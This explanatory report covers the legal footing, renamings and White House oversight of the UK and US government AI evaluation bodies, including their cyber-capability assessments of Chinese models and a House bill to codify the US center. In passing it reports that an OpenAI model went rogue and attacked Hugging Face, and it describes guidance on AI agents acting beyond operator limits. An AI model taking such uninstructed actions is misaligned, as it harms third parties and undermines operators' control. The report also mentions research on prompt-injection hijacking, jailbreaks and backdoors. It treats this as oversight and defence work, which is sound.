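# Government AI evaluation bodies: legal basis, renaming, and survival across changes of administration

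## What government AI evaluation bodies do and where their legal authority comes from

A government AI evaluation body is a state-funded technical office that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023. An international network of such bodies now has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Union, according to the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

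Ministers or departments, rather than legislatures, created most of these offices, so a new government can usually redirect or close one without a legislative vote. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US center is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

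### One evaluation, from task to published result

In July 2026 the two bodies tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out a cyberattack. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy, by July 27. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23.

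One of their tests used a cyber range, a network that experts build for practice attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's systems with about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network, like an intruder who has already broken in, and has to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

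Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks as of June, and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole chain once in ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models had finished it six or seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that the range is easier than a real network because nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers deliberately included a route through it.

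The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% against GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on this benchmark alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

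That was all the two bodies could do. Neither had any power to make Moonshot hold back the weights.

The value of a government test is easier to see when the developer has published its own scores. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported results in 2026 that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it level with one about eight months old. Part of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and is scored on hidden test cases. V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores were closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, at 74% and 81%.

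To get one figure out of many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once, then looks for when the American frontier had the same ability. On CAISI's rescaled version of the numbers, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 14 times higher. The eight-month lag depends on the mix of tests and would change if CAISI did not weight its five subject areas equally. But CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and did not choose them by their results, so its figure is probably more trustworthy than the developer's.

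### How such a body differs from a standards body and a regulator

A standards body writes documents that describe how to build, measure or test a kind of product. NIST explains that in the United States, private non-profit groups such as the National Fire Protection Association and the engineers' organization IEEE usually write these documents. An evaluation body examines a specific product to find out what it does. The US center does some of both. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists both help with voluntary standards and evaluations of American and foreign models. In late 2026 the center was seeking public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

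A regulator can compel a company to hand over documents, fine it or keep its products off the market. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, stated that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

Evaluation bodies therefore depend on developers' consent, given through voluntary testing agreements, at least for models that are not yet public. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It also reported that developers often handed over versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see the full range of a model's abilities. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article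 in the AI policy publication Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer judged it the more influential of the two, so influence does not depend only on legal powers.

### The ladder of legal footings

How easily a government can get rid of such a body depends mostly on the kind of act that created it. The table lists the legal bases from weakest to strongest.

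| Legal footing | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial announcement | The minister, the prime minister, or a successor | Another announcement |
| Executive order (US) | The president or a successor | Another order; a court can also block one that exceeds the president's powers |
| A department's internal organization, under powers the legislature has delegated | The head of the department or agency | An internal decision |
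| A line in a spending bill | The legislature | Leaving the line out the next year |
| Authorizing statute | The legislature, in the US with the president's signature or a veto override | A repealing act, or a sunset date already in the law |
| Statute with protected leadership or independent funding | The same, and the courts | Repeal, or a ruling that the protection is unconstitutional |

Britain's prime minister launched the UK institute in November 2023 with a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding paper went to Parliament for information, not as a bill, and gave the institute no basis in statute. In July 2026 another announcement, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, moved responsibility for the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Reorganizing by announcement is quick, but the Institute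 for Government, a British think tank, warned that month that moving responsibilities out of the science department would create uncertainty and a loss of focus.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that President Trump's June 2026 order asked developers to let the government see their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. The president could tell the National Security Agency and NIST to help build the benchmark used to decide which models qualify, because those agencies answer to him. He did not require companies to take part, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. A new president can also easily revoke an order, as Trump did on his first day in office with President Biden's main AI order, from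 October 2023.

The US center outlasted Biden's order because its legal basis is the Commerce Department's power to organize its own offices. Congress has given NIST general functions, which NIST says include providing methods for testing equipment and systems and giving technical advice to government and industry. These functions are broad enough to cover an office that tests AI models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the center new tasks on his own authority, and a later secretary could remove them the same way.

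A president's staff can also act without waiting for the secretary. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order. The White House had already forced out the center's new head in April, days after he started. Assessments appeared again in July. No statute changed during these events because CAISI had no statute to change.

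A line in a spending bill is the weakest legal basis that requires an act of Congress. If the text of the law sets aside a sum for a named center, the department cannot lawfully spend it on something else. But an appropriation usually covers one fiscal year and lapses unless Congress renews it. In that respect it is less secure than an office the department created internally, which can continue for decades if nobody closes it.

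An authorizing statute protects an evaluation body because abolishing it then takes a new law, which needs a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and a president who will sign. Congress often fails to pass bills, so the body tends to survive by default. This is the main argument for codifying the US center, or establishing it in statute. The protection is limited, because Congress can still give the body no money and an administration can leave its posts empty.

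The strongest legal protections are meant to close those gaps. Congress may let the president dismiss the body's head only for misconduct or neglect, or it may fund the body outside the yearly budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders, had both protections until the Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissing its director in 2020.

### A statute for a task and a statute for an organization

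US law has some bearing on AI testing. Congress gave NIST AI duties in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of a defense bill. One of the act's provisions added section 22A to NIST's own statute, codified at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1.

Section 22A uses "shall" for NIST's duties and "may" for powers the director can choose to use. NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI, take part in writing them, and support ways to test for bias. It also had to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks within two years. The optional powers cover research on safety and robustness, benchmarks and auditing methods, and, since a 2022 amendment, testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack. A separate 2022 provision, headed "Artificial intelligence" in the U.S. Code, requires the director to keep supporting AI development and to carry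 out the 2020 act.

Section 22A requires NIST to do certain work but does not specify who must do it. It does not create a center or a director's post, and the institutes it mentions are outside research institutes that federal agencies support with grants. If a secretary closed the US center, NIST would still have to do the standards work Congress requires, but could assign it to another laboratory. Testing of frontier models would be easier to end because it is mostly optional under provisions using the word "may", so NIST could stop it without breaching any duty in section 22A.

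A statute can also create the organization itself. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House bill from June 2026, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a center in NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. Because the center's work could overlap with work under section 22A, the bill would require the director to avoid unnecessary duplication.

### Money and expiry dates

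Congress normally has to act twice to fund a US program. An authorization permits the program and suggests a sum, and an appropriation supplies the money. Congress may appropriate more or less than the suggested sum, or nothing. Section 22A authorized $64 million for fiscal 2021, rising in steps to $93.7 million for fiscal 2025, and gives no figure for later years. NIST's duties continue because they have no expiry date, and Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations run out.

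The same caution applies to the sums in bills about the center. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year. A longer bipartisan draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. The difference gives some indication of the sponsors' ambitions, but neither authorization would provide any money without an appropriation.

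Under a sunset clause in the House bill, the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, even though it authorizes funding through fiscal 2032. If Congress did not act, the center would lose its own basis in statute, but the secretary could presumably keep it open under NIST's general powers, as is the case now.

### What is in dispute

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the center into law, argued for continuity at a House hearing in 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him calling it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Agencies that had a statute, and evaluation bodies that have operated without one, give some evidence on whether a statute would prevent that.

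Obernolte also said that the center had kept many of the same functions under both administrations, although its name and mission statement had changed. It is unclear how far that is true, or whether a body with a new name and focus is still the same body.

The last dispute is about who the testing is for. Obernolte described the center's evaluations as a "regulatory toolbox" for sector regulators, the agencies with legal power over a single field such as medicines, cars or banking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the same hearing that he also wanted the center written into law, but that it should focus on standards. Because they disagreed about the center's purpose, it remains open whether one technical body should supply test tools to all those regulators or leave each to build its own.

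## The US center under three names, 2023 to 2026

Much of the record is public, so readers can check Obernolte's remark that the center kept many of the same functions while its name and mission statement changed. In the spring of 2026, between the center's two renamings, White House officials gave it a series of instructions that affected its work more than either new name did.

### Founding, and the loss of the 2023 order

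President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on October 30, 2023. The following month, the Commerce Department used its own powers to set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The order gave NIST work on AI testing and guidelines but did not create the institute.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NIST's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the results to be published. The institute published some anyway, including those of pre-release tests that it ran with the UK institute in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It could have stopped publishing later without breaching the agreements.

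President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. According to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*, a second order that week set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under Biden's. The institute was an obvious candidate for this, but it continued to operate under its old name for more than four months.

Revoking Biden's order did not automatically close the institute, because the office rested on Commerce's own powers. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a fact sheet, lists executive orders as one ground for its AI work, alongside congressional mandates, federal policies, industry's needs and NIST's own expertise. Commerce could still have closed the institute, and the January review gave the department a reason to consider doing so. Keeping the institute was a political choice, and the department gave no legal argument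 for it when it announced the decision in June.

### The first renaming, June 2025

The Commerce Department announced the change, which dropped "safety" from the center's name, in a statement by Lutnick on June 3, 2025. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards".

The statement also gave CAISI a list of duties, which are better evidence of what changed than the new name. Several would have suited the old institute. CAISI was to write AI security guidelines with the rest of NIST, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. The evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical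 weapons". CAISI was also to coordinate testing with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

Other duties reflected the new administration's priorities. CAISI was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track international competition, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for American dominance of international standards, a duty that makes it partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

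Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

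Carvao and MacKenzie were looking at different things, and each has some evidence. The center's list of duties supports Carvao, since protecting American companies from foreign rules has little to do with safety. Its daily work supports MacKenzie. Two people who knew the center's role told Transformer in July 2026 that it was testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years. Some of the same experts were still there, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who leads the center's work on AI safety.

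### What CAISI did with its new tasks

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a government-wide list of policies. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, the plan gave the center seventeen tasks. They covered AI security research, national security evaluations, the global AI race, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards.

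That page gives more concrete examples. CAISI was studying whether attackers could hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents read, and whether testers could detect backdoors. It was evaluating how well models could find and exploit software flaws and design biological molecules. Some projects had little to do with danger, such as measuring how much AI raises people's productivity or checking whether popular benchmarks are statistically sound. CAISI described itself as "a startup within government" and had offices in San Francisco and Washington.

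The list included measuring foreign political bias in models. CAISI did this in its evaluation of several DeepSeek models, published in September 2025, which was also part of its duty to assess adversaries' systems. The evaluation compared the Chinese company's models with American ones on ability, cost and security, and tested how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also fell under the duty to assess adversaries' systems.

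After the first renaming, CAISI's best-known public assessments all covered Chinese models, first DeepSeek's, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Safety Institute's joint reports in 2024 had covered American models. CAISI kept testing American models privately, but the US government told the public less about them. As a sign of this, Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because the companies choose which findings to credit.

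### April and May 2026: a director and a notice

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times reported that some officials had the same impression and that the White House had asked Burns to resign. Chris Fall succeeded him.

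The management above the director changed at about the same time. In October the broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him. If the official's timing is right, the White House helped run the center from about April, before the June order and well before it got its third name.

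On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release and do joint research on security. The notice soon disappeared from the government's website, but an emailed copy survives as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. According to the notice, NIST had also renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The June 2025 changes therefore affected the center's agreements with developers, although the new terms are not public.

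Transformer reported that Commerce gave no explanation for taking the notice down. The Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order. Removing a notice does not cancel an agreement, and CAISI apparently kept testing. But companies and other agencies could reasonably conclude that the center no longer controlled its own announcements.

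### The June 2 order

Executive Order 14409 gave the most important decision about frontier models to another agency. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts three officials in charge and gives them 60 days to produce two things. The officials are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the cyber defense agency CISA.

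The first was a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The second was the voluntary framework for early access, which also lets a developer ask whether a model qualifies. The 30-day window comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The three officials must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, and several others. The order does not mention CAISI.

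*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the signed order with a draft from May and found two notable differences. The signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult, and it cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considered it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen over a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet them, and the public cannot comment on them as it can on a NIST draft.

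CAISI still had a possible role on paper, because its duty was to lead unclassified evaluations and the NSA's process is classified. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order leaves unclear which organizations should do the technical work of benchmarking, so CAISI's staff could have done much of it. Transformer reported in July that the center was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and the Reuters summary in October also included it in the testing framework.

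Some administration officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and they were upset with Cairncross for taking more control of the process. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security considerations more weight. OpenAI, on the other side, lobbied for CAISI to keep its power. A national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5 also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

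How the framework works in practice is largely secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents.

### The halt to public reports

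The Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models and working with other agencies internally after the June instruction to stop publishing assessments. The halt therefore limited what outsiders could learn, at least at first.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* is dated July 8, 2026, and NIST released it on July 17. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI also found it potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but cautioned that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute followed on July 23.

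It is unclear why these two were published despite the halt. Both were about Chinese models with public or soon-to-be-public weights, so publication did not require any American developer's consent and may have suited the administration's interest in competition with China. The halt may also have been loosening by then.

If so, the change did not last. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8. The story also says, more broadly, that the center had "stopped publishing its research". This is too strong if it includes guidance, which NIST and the center kept issuing in October and November. It fits model assessments better, since the latest known one, the Kimi K3 report, predates Congress's questions.

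The halt also hurt the government. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Commerce, the center's department, formally made the Anthropic decision. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But the decision actually resulted from a contest between Bessent, the White House chief of staff, the investor David Sacks, business leaders and others with access to the president. CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on it. Without a public assessment to compare with the outcome, outsiders could not tell whether the decision matched the evidence.

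### Executive Order 14434 and the third name

On September 29 Trump signed order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to change older regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order does not concern testing. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full.

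Under the order, "Super Intelligence" (SI) covers whatever 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already defines as artificial intelligence, a broad class of machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so an ordinary spam filter could count as SI. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so the government's new usage is likely to confuse readers who know the older one. Kratsios had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

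In *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, published on Mondaq, lawyers at the firm Wiley concluded that the order changes terminology but not the scope of any law. They quoted a notice in which NIST promised to update its communications "as directed". By October 12, news reports were using the center's third name.

The order does not mention the center. Other offices also changed names, including the NSA's AI Security Center, which became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The order applies only to non-statutory documents, so it could not have changed a name that Congress had written into law.

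NIST's page for the renamed center repeats the June 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other visible difference is that the new text has "NIST staff" where the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner. CAISSI is still industry's main point of contact and still has the duty to resist foreign regulation.

Its guidance work continued too. On October 16 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks a system, from "SI control incidents," in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that moves money without permission would be an example, unless an attacker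 slipped it an instruction to do so, because the guidance counts that as an instruction. The guidance advises companies to give agents as little access as possible, expect them to find weaknesses in the controls, and have ways to shut them down quickly.

The subject, AI systems slipping out of their operators' control, is one of the oldest concerns in AI safety research, but it is not among the official duties of the center, whose name no longer included "safety". It had become pressing after OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which describes a NIST workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, also traces some of the work to the AI Action Plan. A topic can therefore return under a new name when events make it urgent, or at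 least when nobody with authority objects.

### Where the center sits in the fall of 2026

The center is still part of NIST, though press accounts differ on this. The Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", while other reports had its leaders moving to the White House. But NIST hosts the center's page, and National Law Review's account of the October guidance refers to it as NIST's center. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments by February 22 on a draft from "NIST CAISSI". According to the Associated Press story, the head of the center's "parent institute" was serving as its acting director. Neither of the 2026 executive orders moved the center.

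Staff formally worked in the same place, but whom they answered to did change. On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

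By then the center had no permanent director, as Fall had resigned after a few months. In early October Trump also created a coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its other leaders, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the War Department and the government's personnel office. None is from Commerce. The group reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, so it is another place where AI policy can be settled without the center.

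### Seven items, before and after

The table lists the spring and summer of 2026 separately from the rest of CAISI's history because the White House's instructions came in those months, though the name stayed the same.

| Item | AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to March 2026 | CAISI, April to September 2026 | CAISSI, from fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | AI safety | Industry's contact point for testing, with a focus on security and competition | Same | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
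| Tasks | Tests of new models; guidelines | Six duties, then 17 tasks in the AI Action Plan | Same on paper; the NSA decides which models are "covered" | Same six duties |
| Budget | $10 million a year | $10 million a year | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | $10 million a year |
| Staff | No public headcount | No public headcount | One director lasts four days, the next a few months | No permanent director; three senior officials due to move |
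| Developer agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Same two companies | New terms; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join | No known change |
| Publications | Guidance; tests of American models | Guidance; assessments of Chinese models | Halt in June, two assessments in July | Guidance, no known assessments |
| Reporting line | Through NIST to the Commerce Secretary | Same | Secretary shares management with two White House officials | Leaders report to the White House; center stays in NIST |

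Of the rows in the table, the budget changed least. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, and the Associated Press put it at about eight times, because Transformer included the loan money and the Associated Press did not. Both ratios imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

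Staff numbers are less clear. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the center, but gave no figure for either. The Associated Press mentioned departures without saying how many. Kratsios told Congress that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, and he suggested bringing them in for limited "tours of duty". Removing a director after four days, partly because of his former employer, probably made such recruitment harder, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked at the companies that build them.

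For the third name, the table supports the claim that the names mattered little and the instructions mattered a lot. The name came with a government-wide change of vocabulary and did not by itself change any of the seven items. The October move to the White House followed soon afterwards, but the arrangement behind it dated from about April, and the White House official explained the move as a matter of coordination.

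The claim is only partly right about 2025. Lutnick changed the center's mission and tasks on the same day as its name, and both changes later showed in its publications and the terms of its agreements. But its funding, location and reporting line stayed the same. The new duties led to the changes in its publications and agreements, and Lutnick could have assigned them without renaming the AI Safety Institute.

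The 2026 instructions changed the center's leadership, publications and reporting line within about three months, and the June order gave another agency the main decision about cyber risk. None of these changes required a new name, a press release or a vote. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials with stakes in the outcome, which weakens it, but the parts that anyone can check, such as the missing notice and the gap in assessments, fit their accounts.

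The two kinds of change may plausibly be connected. The 2025 duties shifted CAISI toward national security, particularly cyber risk, which is the territory of the NSA and the National Cyber Director. They might have been less interested in an office that had kept to general AI safety, and might have left it alone. But officials' interest grew when models such as Mythos became able to carry out cyberattacks, and that would have drawn in the security agencies whatever the center's duties were.

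### Would closeness to the White House help?

Some people think the center's move toward the White House could help it, because working near the president would bring more prominence and perhaps more funding, the Associated Press reported. The center's record gives this some support, because its trouble in 2026 was mostly that powerful officials made decisions without it, and an office that reports to two of those officials is harder to ignore. One of them, Kratsios, had told Congress in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". The UK institute is also close to the head of government, and Transformer attributed its influence partly to its officials' links to the prime minister and the intelligence services.

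The argument against this closeness is that it lets political officials decide what the testers may say. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could have findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these roles. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but Cairncross, to whom the officials would report, was among those who told the center to stop publishing.

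If the center's main job is to advise the president before a decision, access matters more than publication. But companies, Congress and the public need to see its findings if they are also supposed to rely on them. The British example supports closeness only up to a point, because the UK institute kept publishing while it advised the prime minister. As of November, the closer tie had not visibly increased the US center's funding, which was still $10 million a year.

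## The AI Security and Innovation Act: what a statute would have changed

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, without a dissenting vote. It would be the first law to create the US center by name. The bill's text and much of the center's recent history are public, so it is possible to assess which events of 2025 and 2026 the bill would have prevented.

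### The argument at the January hearing

Obernolte announced the legislation at a House hearing on January 14, 2026. MeriTalk reported that he was building on the recommendations of a bipartisan AI task force he had co-led in the previous Congress. He argued that the government needed an agency with a "long-term mission" rather than a new one under each president.

Obernolte was mainly talking about a risk, which was real because no law would have stopped Lutnick from closing the institute and opening another. His account of what had happened was not quite right, since the Trump administration had kept Biden's institute. Something closer to his complaint happened in June 2026, under the same administration, when some officials thought the president's order had assigned the center's work to a new group.

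Kratsios told the same hearing that codifying the center was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". He put standards first because he thought good ones would help AI spread through many industries. By July, FedScoop reported, he was also talking about the "important work of testing and evaluation" and the money it required.

So the two men could support the same bill while hoping it would protect different things. Of these, the bill's list of duties mostly favors evaluation.

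### The center's name, place and director

The first text the U.S. House of Representatives published is a draft dated June 16. According to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the House received the bill on June 18, and it has five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Obernolte then offered a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted on June 25 with three further amendments.

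Both versions would add a section to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 that keeps the center inside NIST and names it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". That would now be the center's fourth name, though it would bring back the initials CAISI. In both versions, apparently by mistake, the line that adds the section to the act's table of contents still has "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

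The secretary could also study whether to move the center to another part of Commerce or make it a separate agency. Transformer wrote that the bill calls for this study, but the text makes it optional. Any study would have to go to committees in both chambers within 30 days, with recommendations on the center's powers and funding. This suggests that the drafters expected Congress to decide on a move.

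The secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the center's director, who must have suitable experience. The bill sets no term for the director and does not require Senate confirmation, and the secretary would not need a reason to dismiss the director. It also sets no deadline for filling later vacancies.

### Duties

Most of the director's duties concern testing. The director would have to evaluate and improve defenses against seven kinds of attack on AI systems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection (slipping instructions into material the model reads) and model extraction (copying a model by questioning it many times). The director would also have to evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, compare how far each side has advanced, and find out whether companies are adopting voluntary standards and what discourages them from doing so. "Foreign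 adversary" means a "covered nation" under defense procurement law, a term that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bill would also give voluntary testing agreements a basis in law. The director would have to set up a process for developers to agree to classified or unclassified tests for risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAISI was already doing this by choice. Under the bill it could not drop the process, though developers could still decline to take part.

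The list ends with an open-ended item that lets the director do anything else the center's purposes require.

The House Science Committee summarized the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". Several of them go further than that.

| Subject | June 16 draft | Committee's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the center focuses on | "Covered frontier systems", as defined by the center and the under secretary | "Covered artificial intelligence systems", defined in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence, CISA and others |
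| Work on defenses against attack | All AI systems | Covered systems only |
| Voluntary agreements | Open to any able developer or evaluator | Closed to those located in a foreign adversary |
| Standards and guidelines | Center helps NIST's laboratories develop them, and publishes them after consulting developers | Center helps NIST's laboratories develop them, with no duty to publish |
| American leadership in AI | Center must "ensure" it | Center must support activities to ensure it |
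| Outside advice | Developers, before the center publishes standards | Small businesses, academics and nonprofits, where the director sees fit |
| Review of publications | No rule | NIST's internal review, where the director finds it practicable |
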